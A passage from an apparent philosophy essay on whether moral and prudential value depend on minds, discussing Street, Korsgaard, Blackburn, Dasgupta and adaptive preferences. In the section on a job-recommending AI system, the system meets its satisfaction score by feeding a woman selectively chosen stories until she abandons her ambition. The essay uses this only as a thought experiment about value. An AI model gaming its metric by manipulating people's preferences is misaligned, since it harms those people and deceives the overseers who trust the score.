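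The last problem, which Egan (2012) raises in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, is what to say if a value is whatever elicits a certain response in us and we do not all respond alike. One answer is that nothing is a value unless everyone would value it. That could leave us with very few values, since even friendship would not be a value if one person would not value it. Requiring only a majority avoids this but makes value depend on how many people respond in the right way. The relativist answer is that different people have different values. A claim such as "solitude is valuable" would then be true for some speakers and false for others, and someone who denied it might not be disagreeing with anyone.

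### Can a response-dependent theory be realist?

LeBar's *Response-Dependent Realism* argues that response-dependent theories are closer to realism than many of their defenders think. They are compatible with a modest realism, which requires only that moral judgments be capable of truth. LeBar thinks that a good response-dependent theory can also do much to meet the demands behind robust realism.

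The table partly supports this. A theory that appeals to an informed and impartial observer does well in every column, so a robust realist who rejects it has to say what is missing.

Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, finds a similar closeness in Street's terminology. Street defines antirealism as the view that no normative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires as well as moral judgments. Taken at face value, this definition implies that anyone who thinks acts are right because they satisfy people's preferences is an antirealist. Berker thinks that Street in effect avoids this by counting facts about what grounds normative facts as normative facts too. A preference utilitarian can then be a realist, as long as the fact that satisfying preferences makes acts right does not itself depend on attitudes.

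But the same move seems to make Lewis a realist. Lewis grounds value in what we would value, but he does not think our attitudes explain *why* value has that ground. Berker notes that this is awkward for Street, who treats Lewis as a standard antirealist. The move also leaves a consistent antirealist with an endless series of facts, since attitudes must ground each normative fact, the fact that they ground it, the fact that they ground *that*, and so on. Berker suggests that the same few attitudes could ground every fact in the series, so it may be strange but not impossible.

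LeBar might welcome Lewis among the realists, but Lewis and the utilitarian still differ over how far error can go. If the principle of utility holds whatever anyone thinks, then people with perfect information and vivid imaginations could all be indifferent to happiness, and they would be overlooking something that matters. On Lewis's theory, their indifference would show that happiness wasn't a value. A more idealised theory makes such cases rarer, because the subjects who determine value have fewer ways of going wrong, but it still doesn't allow them to be wrong about what is valuable.

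### Street and the coherent Caligula

Constructivists about ethics begin from a person's whole outlook rather than her response to one thing. Kalde (2019), in *Against Moral Mind-Independence*, defines constructivism as the view that moral truths are the output of a hypothetical procedure that applies rational reflection to human attitudes. On his account, constructivists are basic realists but not robust ones. Kalde also writes that moral facts come into existence only once somebody has carried out the procedure. A constructivist who wants to allow for moral error should keep the procedure hypothetical. If somebody had to carry it out first, there would be no fact about whether slavery was wrong until somebody had reflected properly on it.

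Street's version, Humean constructivism, concerns reasons. As Hopster explains it, a person's evaluative standpoint is the full set of her normative judgments. Something is a reason for her if the judgment that it is a reason would withstand scrutiny from the rest of that standpoint, combined with the non-normative facts, so thinking that she has a reason does not by itself give her one.

Hopster gives the example of Laura, who thinks she has reason to order the bluefin tuna. She may care about endangered species but not know that bluefin tuna is one, or know this and fail to connect it with the menu. Or she may value being open to new ideas but never have considered that there could be anything wrong with a dish her parents always ordered. In each case she is mistaken by her own standards, and a friend who knows her well might see this before she does.

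Someone who has no such inconsistency is a problem for Street's view. Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun, who knows all the facts and imagines them vividly, and whose whole outlook supports what he does. On her view, this Caligula has reason to torture. The rest of us may have excellent reasons to stop him, but we can't truly say that he has overlooked a reason of his own not to torture.

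Hopster replies on Street's behalf that we should be careful about our intuitions about Caligula. The historical Caligula was probably confused, impulsive and badly informed, so he may well have been mistaken by the standards of his own values. A perfectly coherent Caligula would be more like a visitor from another planet, which may make the example less troubling in practice. But the realist's objection requires only that such a Caligula be possible. She objects that, on Street's view, the victims' suffering gives him no reason to stop unless something else in his outlook gives him one. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, likewise concludes that Street cannot adequately account for the authority of moral claims.

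Stability is a problem too, since a person's standpoint can change. Hopster considers a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his racism. Suppose that nothing in his old standpoint, even with full information and reflection, gave him reason to reject racism. Then on Street's view he was not mistaken about his reasons at the time. Hopster answers that if the man knows this, it is peculiar for him to criticise his former self for failing to see a reason. That may be true if he is criticising himself for reasoning badly. But he more likely regrets how he treated people, and he can think this was wrong without supposing that he would have realised it by reflecting more.

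### Korsgaard's appeal to agency

Korsgaard tries to show that no Caligula could be coherent. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. According to her, they find reasons in their practical identities, such as being a parent or a nurse. Any of these identities can stop giving a person reasons, but she still needs *some* identity because she is a reflective agent. Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats any reason as binding must therefore value her own humanity, her capacity to act for reasons. She adds that reasons, like the meanings of words, are by nature shareable, so a person cannot value humanity only in herself.

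If every step works, torture conflicts with something that Caligula cannot help valuing. Korsgaard's view would then allow for error, stability and authority, which is much more than Street offers and explains why philosophers looking for an alternative to realism find it attractive. *Kantian Constitutivism as an Alternative to Moral Realism* argues that a related theory, although it too depends on a stance, could account for morality's categorical force, the force it has whatever one wants.

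Many readers reject the step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours. Gibbard challenges it with the example of Caligula, which he introduced in a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. Caligula can grant that his victims have reasons to escape, and understand those reasons perfectly, without treating them as reasons for him. Enoch raises another difficulty, which is that some people may not care whether they count as agents. If agency requires valuing humanity, someone could be content to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent without that commitment. Korsgaard can reply that nobody chooses whether to be an agent, so the question never arises. But it is less clear that something has authority because it is inescapable. I may be unable to stop wanting my neighbour's approval, but that hardly shows that I ought to seek it.

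### Invariance across standpoints

Hopster accepts that Street's view does not provide Korsgaard's guarantee, and proposes that objectivity comes in degrees. A moral judgment is more objective the more varied the standpoints from which it follows. "Don't torture people for fun" follows from nearly every human standpoint, so it is highly objective. A judgment that follows only from the standpoint of twentieth-century vegetarians would be much less objective. In Wygoda Cohen's terms, this is independence without nongroundedness, since standpoints still make the judgment true.

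Hopster thinks this fits how people ordinarily regard morality. In the experiments he reviews, participants consider two people who disagree about an issue and say whether at least one of them must be mistaken. If they answer yes, the researchers take them to regard the issue as objective. In one study, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. In another study, participants gave more relativist answers when the disagreement involved more distant cultures, and the most relativist answers when it involved aliens.

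These results are weaker evidence for degrees of objectivity than they appear. Someone who says that both sides of the abortion debate could be right may be unsure of the answer, or may be trying to be polite about a divisive question. Ordinary opinion about morality could also be wrong, as Hopster accepts.

The proposal secures much of what people want. A whole society can be mistaken about what follows from its members' outlooks. A highly invariant judgment still holds after most changes of attitude, because it follows from the new outlooks as well as the old. Such a judgment also gives nearly everyone a reason of their own to comply.

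But Hopster's treatment of exceptions is troubling. Some judgments are meant to hold from every moral agent's standpoint, and a coherent Caligula could be a counterexample. Hopster suggests we might conclude that he is not a moral agent. But if we exclude people because they reject a judgment, we can make any judgment as invariant as we like, as a slaveholding society could by excluding abolitionists. We would need some other ground for excluding Caligula, such as an inability to follow an argument, and by hypothesis he has no such defect.

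People could also have widely agreed on the wrong view. Suppose that every human outlook, however coherent and well informed, had supported cruelty to animals. The permissibility of that cruelty would then be as invariant across human outlooks as the wrongness of torture is now. A realist will say that everyone would be terribly mistaken, but on Hopster's account that would not be true from any standpoint, unless the animals have standpoints that count.

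### Evolution as a cause of our values

Evolution partly explains why human outlooks are so similar. Parents who thought they had reason to protect their children tended to leave more descendants than parents who didn't. Street argues that this is a problem for realism. If there are normative truths independent of our attitudes, either natural selection pushed our judgments towards them or it did not. If it did not, our judgments could be mostly right only by an enormous coincidence. If it did, Street thinks the realist must say that true judgments helped our ancestors to reproduce *because* they were true. The simpler explanation is that parents fed their children because they judged that they should.

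Even if this dilemma worked, it would not show directly that attitudes make things valuable. Evolution, like upbringing, helps to cause our moral beliefs, but this leaves open what grounds the moral facts. As Berker points out, the argument supports at most the conclusion that either normative facts depend on attitudes or we know very little about them. Street dismisses the second, sceptical option as implausible without arguing against it.

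Berker then describes how a realist can avoid the coincidence. Suppose you intend to stay at home tomorrow and tell me so. My judgment today that you will stay at home doesn't cause you to stay, and your staying doesn't cause my judgment. Your intention explains both. Similarly, feeding children keeps them alive and well. This helped cause our ancestors' descendants to judge that parents should feed their children, and it also makes it true that they should. The first connection is causal and the second is grounding, and together they explain why the judgment fits the fact.

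Street objects that the realist is assuming a moral claim, that children's welfare makes feeding them right, and argues that evolution influenced our belief in that claim too. She compares the realist to someone who judges that there are six chairs in a room and concludes from this judgment alone that his eyesight is reliable. A better account of its reliability would explain why creatures that failed to see solid objects would bump into them and get hurt. The objection has some force, but it is now less about evolution than about the old problem of how anyone can show that their most basic ways of thinking are reliable without using them.

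Berker argues that Street faces that problem too. On her theory, Laura's judgments about her own reasons are mostly true because those judgments, when they don't conflict, determine what reasons she has. But if Laura judges that her friend Louis has reason to stop eating tuna, the truth of that judgment depends on his standpoint rather than hers. Street could reply that evolution gave Laura and Louis similar values, so Laura is likely to be right about him. That would be a good explanation, but like the realist's, it combines a common cause with an assumption about what grounds reasons.

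## Whether mind-independence is a moral claim, or a clear claim at all

Street and her realist critics disagree about whether our attitudes ground our reasons, but both sides treat this as a metaphysical question. Some philosophers think it is a moral question. On their view, "cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it" is a moral claim, and someone with no interest in metaphysics could accept it. Others think the line between what depends on minds and what doesn't is too unclear, or too unimportant, to divide realists from their opponents.

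### Independence as a moral verdict

According to expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, someone who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief that the act has a certain property. Expressivists explain what "wrong" means by describing this attitude, not anything the word refers to.

Warenski points out that expressivism does not imply that acts are wrong because we disapprove of them. Someone who says that snow is white expresses a belief, but she is talking about snow, not about her belief. Similarly, someone who says that stealing is wrong expresses disapproval without saying that she disapproves.

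Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism goes further. Its aim is to start from expressivism and earn the right to say things that only realists seem entitled to say, including that morality doesn't depend on our minds. Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* divides his treatment of independence into four steps:

1. "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" means the same as "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong".
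2. An expressivist theory of conditionals tells us what state of mind the second sentence expresses.
3. An expressivist theory of negation tells us what state of mind someone expresses by denying it.
4. Both the sentence and its denial are therefore moral claims, and we can choose between them on moral grounds.

Blackburn writes that "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing." If someone says that the wrongness of kicking dogs depends on people's attitudes, he takes this as a moral claim, finds it repugnant and denies it. Someone who accepted it would be ready to stop objecting to dog-kicking as soon as people stopped minding.

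Ronald Dworkin and Matthew Kramer also treat objectivity as a moral doctrine. *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory* (Väyrynen 2018) summarises their view as holding that theories about the status of morality are themselves moral theories, or that we must settle them by moral argument. The village that condemns remarriage shows why someone might think so. A relativist who says that a widow acts wrongly by remarrying because her neighbours disapprove may think she is describing morality from outside, but she has sided with the neighbours against the widow.

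If asserting mind-independence is making a moral claim, hearing someone assert it doesn't tell us which metaethical theory she holds. Köhler concludes that quasi-realism proper is a first-order normative view, and he distinguishes it from "conciliatory expressivism", a metaethical view. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists about normative properties can use the quasi-realist's strategy. Critics object that reductive realism implies that two people who make conflicting normative judgments can both be right, and Streumer thinks reductive realists can reply as expressivists do.

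Väyrynen defends a related conclusion without assuming expressivism. He argues that any claim about what is normatively relevant is itself normative, because it at least partly answers the question of what to do. If two moral theories agree about which acts are wrong and differ only about what makes them wrong, we would expect that difference to be a moral one. "Kicking puppies is wrong because of the pain it causes" is therefore as much a moral claim as "kicking puppies is wrong", and the same seems true of "remarriage is wrong because the village disapproves".

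But he allows that such a claim may belong to metaphysics as well, whereas the challenge to realism needs independence to be *only* a moral matter. In *The Unity of Grounding*, Berker argues that there is fundamentally one grounding relation and that we can't do normative ethics without it. He infers that no normative ethics is free of metaethics. If he and Dworkin are both right, the relativist's claim about the widow could be both bad ethics and bad metaphysics.

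### What "because" means

Most critics of Blackburn attack his fourth step, saying that he ignores a metaethical reading of the sentence. Berker instead attacks the first step, arguing that "wrong because we disapprove" is a claim about grounding, and that no conditional about what would happen if we stopped disapproving means the same thing.

He adapts a counterexample from Michael DePaul. Suppose that utilitarianism is true and that a certain act maximises happiness. If the act didn't maximise happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. Blackburn's translation then implies both that the act is required because it maximises happiness and, falsely, that it maximises happiness because it is required.

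Blackburn could retreat to the weaker view that the "because" sentence implies the conditional but doesn't mean the same thing. He would still reject the dependence by rejecting the conditional. Berker answers that this leaves the "because" sentence without a meaning, and that even the implication is doubtful. An act that is wrong on two separate grounds, like the kick that hurts a dog and breaks its ribs, would still be wrong without one of them.

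Expressivism's lack of an account of grounding causes problems beyond the debate about mind-independence. Without such an account, an expressivist can't even explain what it means to say that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them.

Berker also gives what I think is the best reply. We use "because" for grounding, as when a shirt is coloured because it is red, but also for the basis of an attitude or an act, as when a woman dislikes a man because he lies. He proposes that talk of normative grounding expresses attitudes together with their bases. Someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them expresses disapproval based on the belief that it hurts them, while someone who says that it is wrong because we disapprove expresses disapproval based on a belief about our disapproval. Most people do not have this second attitude and can object to it in others. Blackburn can therefore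 keep his moral verdict without his first step.

Berker's proposal also handles more complicated explanations. If I said I would return your book on Tuesday, then its being Tuesday is part of why I ought to return it, and my approval of returning it rests partly on my belief that it is Tuesday. A critic might grant that the dog's pain makes the kick wrong but suspect expressivists of thinking that the pain counts because we love dogs. On Berker's proposal, an expressivist can reject this claim too. The claim would express disapproval that is based on a belief about the dog's pain, and that has this basis because of a further belief that we love dogs. The expressivist can say that her own disapproval of the kick is based on the dog's pain without depending on that further belief.

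However, the reply has trouble with the other half of Plato's question. A realist wants to say that she disapproves of kicking dogs because it is wrong. According to the expressivist, to believe that kicking dogs is wrong just is to disapprove of it, so she seems to be reporting a disapproval based on itself. Allan Gibbard and Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that expressivists should avoid the sentence and cite the dog's pain instead. He answers that they still have to explain what the sentence means, and that whoever says it surely isn't reporting an attitude based on itself. This is a problem for expressivism, but it concerns why we disapprove of acts, not whether our disapproval makes them wrong.

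*If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing* raises a different objection. We often accept a general principle because it accounts for verdicts we have already reached. A Kantian's disapproval of treating people as mere means may rest partly on her disapproval of lying. On Berker's proposal, she should say that treating people as mere means is wrong because lying is wrong, which reverses the explanation she accepts.

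The paper's alternative compares moral claims to orders. A parent says, "Louise, go to your room, because you told your brother to shut up!" An order doesn't state a fact, so nothing grounds it. The "because" instead suggests a more general order, such as to go to your room whenever you say that to a family member. In the same way, "lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means" presents the ban on lying as a case of a more general ban on treating people as mere means.

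An example from the philosopher Marc Lange shows how generalising can explain something without giving its grounds. Typing three digits along a row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad, and then the same digits in reverse order, gives a number such as 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. If *a* is the first digit and *d* the step from each digit to the next, every such number equals 1221(91*a* + 10*d*), and 1221 is 37 × 33. This explains what the numbers have in common, although the formula doesn't seem to be what *makes* 123321 divisible by 37.

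If normative explanation works like this, an expressivist can say that wrongness has no grounds at all. It doesn't depend on our disapproval or, at least in the metaphysician's sense, on the dog's pain. Realists and expressivists then differ metaphysically again, because even if both deny that disapproval grounds wrongness, they disagree about whether anything does.

### Why the expressivist's verdict may not be enough

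Nick Zangwill argued against Blackburn that the claim of mind-independence can't be an ordinary moral opinion. Someone can dispute an ordinary moral opinion and still make moral judgments, but anyone who thought that judging an act wrong made it wrong would no longer be making them, because making a moral judgment requires knowing that it could be mistaken.

Neil Sinclair's answer, which Warenski examines, appeals to the purpose of moral judgment. If its purpose is to coordinate people's attitudes and actions, we have to offer one another reasons that might persuade. My disapproval of kicking dogs gives you no reason to share it, whereas the dogs' pain might. So anyone who makes moral judgments competently must treat moral questions as independent of her own attitudes. Mind-independence can then be both a moral commitment and part of what it takes to think morally.

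Warenski accepts this much but asks about the principles behind the reasons. Pain is a reason not to torture dogs only given some principle against causing needless suffering. A man might gradually become indifferent to animals, until the principles he would accept on reflection allow him to torture them for fun. If a principle is correct for him whenever it survives what he counts as improvement, then his new principles are correct.

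The expressivist might instead say that correct principles are those that serve coordination well. This gives her a standard that the man could fail to meet. But judgments about which principles meet it look like beliefs about a matter of fact, and she denied that moral judgments are such beliefs. Warenski suggests that she treat a few fundamental principles as limit cases that expressivism doesn't have to explain.

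She could also refuse to define correctness and just condemn the man by her own standards, but this would be open to the same complaint as her reply to the slaveholder.

### The outside anthropologist

Rosen challenges the distinction without relying on expressivism. On the threatening reading of Custom, remarriage in the village is wrong simply because the villagers disapprove of it. A visiting anthropologist learns that it is wrong, but she had to discover this and could have been mistaken, and her own attitudes had nothing to do with it. To her, the fact looks as objective as the depth of the village well. We can imagine such an observer for any fact about anyone's attitudes, so it is hard to see what a fact loses by depending on them.

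The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective* replies that whenever one person invents something, somebody else can discover that she did. We might discover that the pavlova was invented by Australians and not New Zealanders, but they still invented it. The entry's other example is a world as Berkeley described it, containing only minds and their ideas. When Fred thinks "there is a table" in this world, he is right because he has the idea of a table. An angel who studied Fred's mind could discover this without having caused it, yet Fred's thought is plainly not objective in the sense that realists about tables mean. The possibility of an outside investigator therefore doesn't show that a fact is objective.

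Another reply makes mind-dependence relative to a perspective, so that the wrongness of remarriage would be subjective for the villagers and objective for the anthropologist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this coherent but unattractive, since philosophers have usually taken mind-dependence to be absolute. The reply also has the strange result that "Fred is in pain" would be subjective from Fred's perspective and objective from ours. If the same were true of the wrongness of kicking a dog, it would be subjective from the dog's perspective, even though the dog has no opinion about ethics that could settle whether the kick was wrong.

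We can avoid the relativity by asking whether *any* group's attitudes settle the matter. The anthropologist can misjudge whether remarriage is wrong in the village, but the villagers together can do so only by misreading their own feelings. She and the villagers can agree on this. No group's attitudes settle the chemistry of Jupiter, and a realist will say that no group's attitudes settle whether kicking dogs is wrong.

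I think this answers the charge of unclarity, but Rosen could still ask why the difference matters to metaphysics. According to Dasgupta's *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (2025), Rosen thought the contrast between what is "in us" and what is "in the world" came from an older picture of the self as outside nature. If we are embodied minds, our attitudes are part of the world too. Dasgupta thinks Rosen goes too far, because even embodied thinkers might differ from the rest of the world in a way that marks a real division. But he also thinks believing in such a division commits us to more than most people realise.

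### Offside and the right concepts

Dasgupta counts a judgment as subjective if it depends on a point of view, and a point of view need not be mental. For example, whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on which side of the table you sit on. He also thinks we can ask of any judgment both whether it is true and whether it uses the right concepts.

His main example is the offside rule in football. Slightly simplified, an attacker is offside if she is closer to the opponents' goal than the second-last opponent when a teammate passes to her. Whether she is offside depends on where the players are, not on the referee's tastes or opinions. In 1866, the rule referred to the third-last opponent instead. A referee who used the 1866 concept today could say something true about the players' positions, but would be judging the wrong thing. Today's concept is the right one only because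 the game it produces suits us. By contrast, many philosophers think that "electron" and "negatively charged" mark divisions that existed before anybody had words for them.

Moral judgments might resemble the referee's. The wrongness of kicking a dog could depend only on what happens to the dog, while our having the concept *wrong* rather than a rival reflected our interests. Most of the proposed criteria for when dependence on minds undermines objectivity would not cover this case, because they apply to what makes the kick wrong, not to why we should think in terms of wrongness.

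Dasgupta's argument is roughly this:

1. A judgment is fully objective only if its truth, and the rightness of its concepts, are both independent of any point of view.
2. Whether concepts are right independently of us is an irreducibly normative question.
3. A judgment's truth can be independent of us, in a metaphysically important sense, only if the line between thinker and world is a real division and not just one that suits us.
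4. A real division is one that it is right to think in terms of, independently of us.
5. So both kinds of objectivity require irreducibly normative facts.

The second step uses an imagined community that sorts gemstones by whether they are grue. Its members say true things, but we think they use the wrong concepts. Suppose we explain this by saying that green is a *natural* property, meaning one that the world itself privileges, and that it is right to use concepts of natural properties. The other community can say that grue is *gratural* and that it is *gright* to use concepts of gratural properties. Both communities are correct, and the facts they cite don't depend on either of them. As with Clarke-Doane's *ought* and *ought-twin*, any further property we cite in favour of one side will have a twin on the other. Dasgupta concludes that at some point one property must have normative significance,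 and not in virtue of anything else.

For the third step, suppose you are looking at a square. The figure seems to be square whatever your point of view. But you have the property of *being such that the figure has four equal sides and four equal angles*. We would naturally count this odd property as part of the world rather than part of your point of view. If the world contains no privileged divisions, another community could just as legitimately count it as part of your point of view, and then the figure's squareness would depend on a point of view. In calling the figure's shape "independent of us", we would only be reporting where we had drawn the line between thinker and world.

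Dasgupta doesn't believe in irreducibly normative facts, so he thinks nothing is objective in this sense. He denies that this makes everything subjective in an equally deep sense, because that would also require a real division between ourselves and the world. On his view, judgments can still be objective in a thin sense, given where we happen to draw that division.

Many robust realists can accept Dasgupta's argument but reject his conclusion, because they already believe in irreducibly normative facts. They might even welcome the argument. Critics often treat such facts as an unnecessary posit that physics does without, but the argument implies that the objectivity of physics depends on them too.

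Someone who rejects such facts can ask how much the thin sense of objectivity leaves out. Everyone in the stadium can be wrong about whether the striker was offside, and the players' positions don't change when the crowd changes its mind. If the wrongness of kicking dogs is objective to that degree, people can be wrong about it, and it doesn't change when their opinions do. The thin sense doesn't provide an answer to people who use a rival to our concept of wrongness and see no reason to switch. But a reformer who argues with her neighbours about discrimination usually has a more ordinary problem, since they share her concept and she thinks they are misapplying it.

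### Mind-dependent parts of reality

*Mind-Independence, Realism, and Reality*, which Thompson published in the same year, questions the importance of the line between what depends on minds and what doesn't. It challenges the idea that serious metaphysics studies only what is independent of minds, which would exclude much of the social world and perhaps colours and moral properties.

In one proposal, Thompson develops the view that real divisions depend partly on our interests. On this proposal, a concept marks a real division if it has a central role in our best theory. How good a theory is depends partly on how well the evidence confirms it and partly on how simple and explanatory it is for creatures like us. The concept of gender could therefore mark a real division even if gender is a social construction. Sider considers this sort of view a disaster, because if the divisions depend on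 us, so does every claim to objectivity that relies on them. Thompson answers that the evidence still limits what we can say, and that Sider has no reliable way to detect mistakes about divisions that are wholly independent of us.

Thompson's other proposal keeps the definition of realism but changes what counts as reality. On this proposal, reality includes whatever has a secure enough place in our best system of explanations, either because it explains other things or because other things explain it. Social kinds qualify, but star signs don't, because psychological, social and physical facts better explain whatever astrologers claim to explain. Thompson expects moral facts to qualify, since they are central to explaining how we behave. She adds that we needn't be moral realists to accept this, because a fact can be part of reality and still depend on minds.

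A sceptic will answer that our *beliefs* about cruelty explain our behaviour just as well as the wrongness of cruelty would. But if moral facts do qualify, the wrongness of kicking dogs would be part of reality, and so might the wrongness of remarriage on the threatening reading of Custom. Even if we stopped treating mind-dependence as a kind of unreality, the widow would still want to know whether her neighbours could be mistaken. Thompson leaves room for that question and, in *Grounding objectivity*, proposes her own criterion, in terms of grounding, for telling the objective from the subjective.

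### What would be left of the criteria

If mind-independence is only a moral claim, as Blackburn holds, then the criteria for when dependence on minds undermines objectivity are moral views about what we should base our attitudes on. The criteria can still classify cases if our line between thinkers and the world has no special status, but the classification then reflects where we happen to draw that line.

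| Criterion | If independence is only a moral claim | If nothing privileges the line between thinker and world |
|---|---|---|
| Relation of dependence | "Wrong because we disapprove" is a moral view that we can reject, whether it concerns grounds or counterfactuals | Some facts still ground others, but which grounds count as "ours" reflects our classification |
| Kind of mental state | A rule against basing moral disapproval on people's stances, with exceptions for cases such as Consent | Stances still differ from pains in ways that matter to us |
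| Whose mental state | A view about whose feelings count, which is ordinary ethics | The criterion loses most, because it relies directly on where one thinker ends |
| Normative relevance | Little changes, since claims about what counts in favour of acts were already moral claims | We can still ask whether an attitude makes something count, but with no privileged test of what belongs to the attitude |
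| Grounds of moral principles | "Happiness matters only because Ada endorses it" is a bad moral view | Principles may still rest on attitudes, in the thin sense |

The thin sense is enough for most of the criteria's purposes. We can still distinguish a hospital where happiness matters whatever Ada thinks from one where it matters only because of her. Parents on the ward would have the same reasons to prefer the first.

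The moral reading changes more, because the criteria could no longer separate realists from expressivists. An expressivist such as Blackburn would reject Ada's principle as firmly as any realist. But the moral reading easily handles the relativist whose principle is that one should defer to one's culture. She was a problem for Morton's account because she denies that anyone's approval makes her principle true. On the moral reading, Blackburn can reply that she gives bad advice to widows.

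## Human preferences as value, as its source and as evidence

Someone who is sure that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it may still think that what is good for a person depends largely on what that person wants. For example, a widow who would rather live alone does not benefit when her aunt finds her a husband. Whether this dependence threatens objectivity depends on which of at least three roles the preference plays.

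Suppose Irene wanted to become a ship's pilot, but the harbour authority took only men. She applied repeatedly, then gave up hope and went to work in a shop. At forty she prefers the shop, and she would turn down a pilot's job if the authority offered her one. Philosophers call a preference like hers adaptive, because she formed it by adjusting her wishes to what she could get.

Irene's preference may matter because getting what one wants is part of what makes a life go well. On this view, preference satisfaction is a *value*. When her preference changes, what is good for her changes too. Becoming a pilot would have been good for her at twenty, and keeping the shop is good for her at forty, but the principle that it is good for people to get what they want stays the same.

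Her preference may instead be the *source* of value. At twenty she thought that adventure makes a life better, and on this view it did improve hers, simply because she preferred adventurous lives. No further principle explains why her preference had this effect. When she comes to prefer quiet, the principle about what makes her life better changes, and adventure no longer does.

Or her preference may only be *evidence* of what is good for her. People often know which lives suit them, so Irene's liking for the shop is some sign that it suits her. If she changes her mind, what is good for her stays the same, and at most we revise our estimate of it. In her case we may not revise it much, because she gave up hope without learning anything new about piloting.

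Whether desires are the source of our reasons or evidence of them affects how they can be mistaken. McCormack points out in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good* that if desires are the source, there is always at least some reason to get the object of a basic desire, so the desire can't be mistaken about that. If desires are evidence, they can mislead us, as some adaptive preferences plausibly do. Other adaptive preferences may be accurate. A dancer who ruins her knee and comes to love teaching may have found out something true about teaching.

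### A system that makes people easier to satisfy

The harbour authority now admits women, and Irene's niece Dora, who works in a shop, wants to be a pilot. The island council sets up an AI system that recommends jobs, and scores it by the share of islanders who have the job they most want. If forty in a hundred islanders want work they can't get, the system can reach a perfect score without finding anyone a new job, as long as it can change what those forty want. It shows Dora true but carefully chosen stories about seasick trainees and contented shopkeepers, and after some months she prefers her job in the shop.

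If preference satisfaction is a value, Dora seems to have gained, since she now has what she wants. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can instead count the preferences she had at the start, when she wanted to be a pilot and presumably also wanted nobody to tamper with her wishes. But if earlier preferences always take priority, it would be good for Irene to have the pilot's job she no longer wants. Another option is to count only preferences that people formed without manipulation. That seems sensible, but then how a person came to want something matters as well as whether she gets it.

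If preferences are the source of value, the system has replaced the standard for judging Dora's life. She is doing well by her new standard but has missed something better by her old one, and nothing independent of both settles whether the replacement was an improvement. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale if persuading everyone to approve of slavery would stop it from being wrong. A defender of the view can appeal to what Dora would want if she knew how the system worked, which helps if knowing this would revive her old ambition.

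If preferences are evidence of value, changing Dora's preferences has not made her work any better for her, just as bending a fuel gauge's needle to "full" adds no fuel. The council has also lost information, because the islanders' preferences used to indicate which jobs suited them and now mostly indicate which preferences were easy for the system to produce. Dora may well be happier than she was, which counts for something if happiness matters, but this doesn't show that her work is better for her, since a mild sedative might also have made her happier.

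### Applying the two criteria

We apply the normative relevance test by removing the preference and asking whether the proposed right-maker still counts. If preference satisfaction is a value, we can describe Irene's preference, like the preference for flannel pyjamas, either as part of what counts in favour of the shop or as what makes the shop's quiet relevant. The dependence is harmless either way, because the principle about getting what one wants explains why her preference matters.

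If Irene's preference is the source of value, the quiet of the shop has no relevance without it, and no further principle explains why the preference ever made the quiet relevant. This dependence undermines objectivity. If her preference is evidence of value, removing it changes nothing that makes the shop good for her. Her preference would then be a reason for belief, like the fingerprints on a gun that Parfit (2001) lists among the facts that give us reasons.

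Morton's account, which is about what moral principles depend on, gives the same results. The principle that it is good for people to get what they want may hold whatever anyone thinks of it, as the principle of utility did on the children's ward. When preference is the source of value, Irene's good depends on her as the hospital's principle depended on Ada. (Morton may not allow principles about one person, but we can replace Irene with an island of people whose preferences make adventure good.) When preference is evidence for a principle, the principle doesn't depend on it.

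| Role of the preference | What changes when it changes | Has Dora gained? | Does the role undermine objectivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Which things are good for her, under a fixed principle | Yes, unless the principle excludes manipulated preferences | No, if the principle doesn't rest on attitudes |
| Source | The principle | Yes by her new standard, no by her old one | Yes |
| Evidence | Our estimate of what is good for her | Not in her work, though perhaps in happiness | No |

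The top row shows how little objectivity guarantees. Someone can hold that people should get whatever they currently want, however they came to want it, and that this principle is true whatever anyone thinks. The principle is mind-independent on both criteria, and it would justify what the system did to Dora. Anyone who objects has to argue on ethical grounds that the principle is mistaken.

### Desire theories of well-being

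According to desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This formula leaves open whether desire is a source of value or its satisfaction is a value. A theorist who thinks the formula would be true even if nobody accepted it treats satisfaction as a value. So a robust realist can accept a desire theory of well-being, and even of some reasons. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, part of a symposium on Marko Jurjako's 2024 book about reasons, Reitsma (2026) makes the similar point that a realist could presumably base some of a person's reasons on her preferences, perhaps those that don't conflict with independent facts about what she ought to do.

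Desire theorists disagree about how to deal with false beliefs. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone wants a gin and tonic but doesn't know that the glass in front of her contains petrol. She seems to have no reason to drink it. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), a reply to his critics, Jurjako concludes that reasons depend on what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Reitsma thinks her actual desires are enough, because her basic desire is for gin and drinking petrol would not satisfy it. Jurjako answers that this already involves some idealisation, because asking what it is advisable for her to do means asking what a better-informed adviser would tell her.

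Reitsma's approach raises the question of whether Irene's preference for the shop is basic. If she prefers the shop only because she thinks the authority still refuses women, her basic desire may still be for the sea, and reading in a newspaper that the authority now accepts women might be enough to make her prefer the sea again. But she has said she would refuse the job even if the authority offered it, so her preference for the shop may by now be basic.

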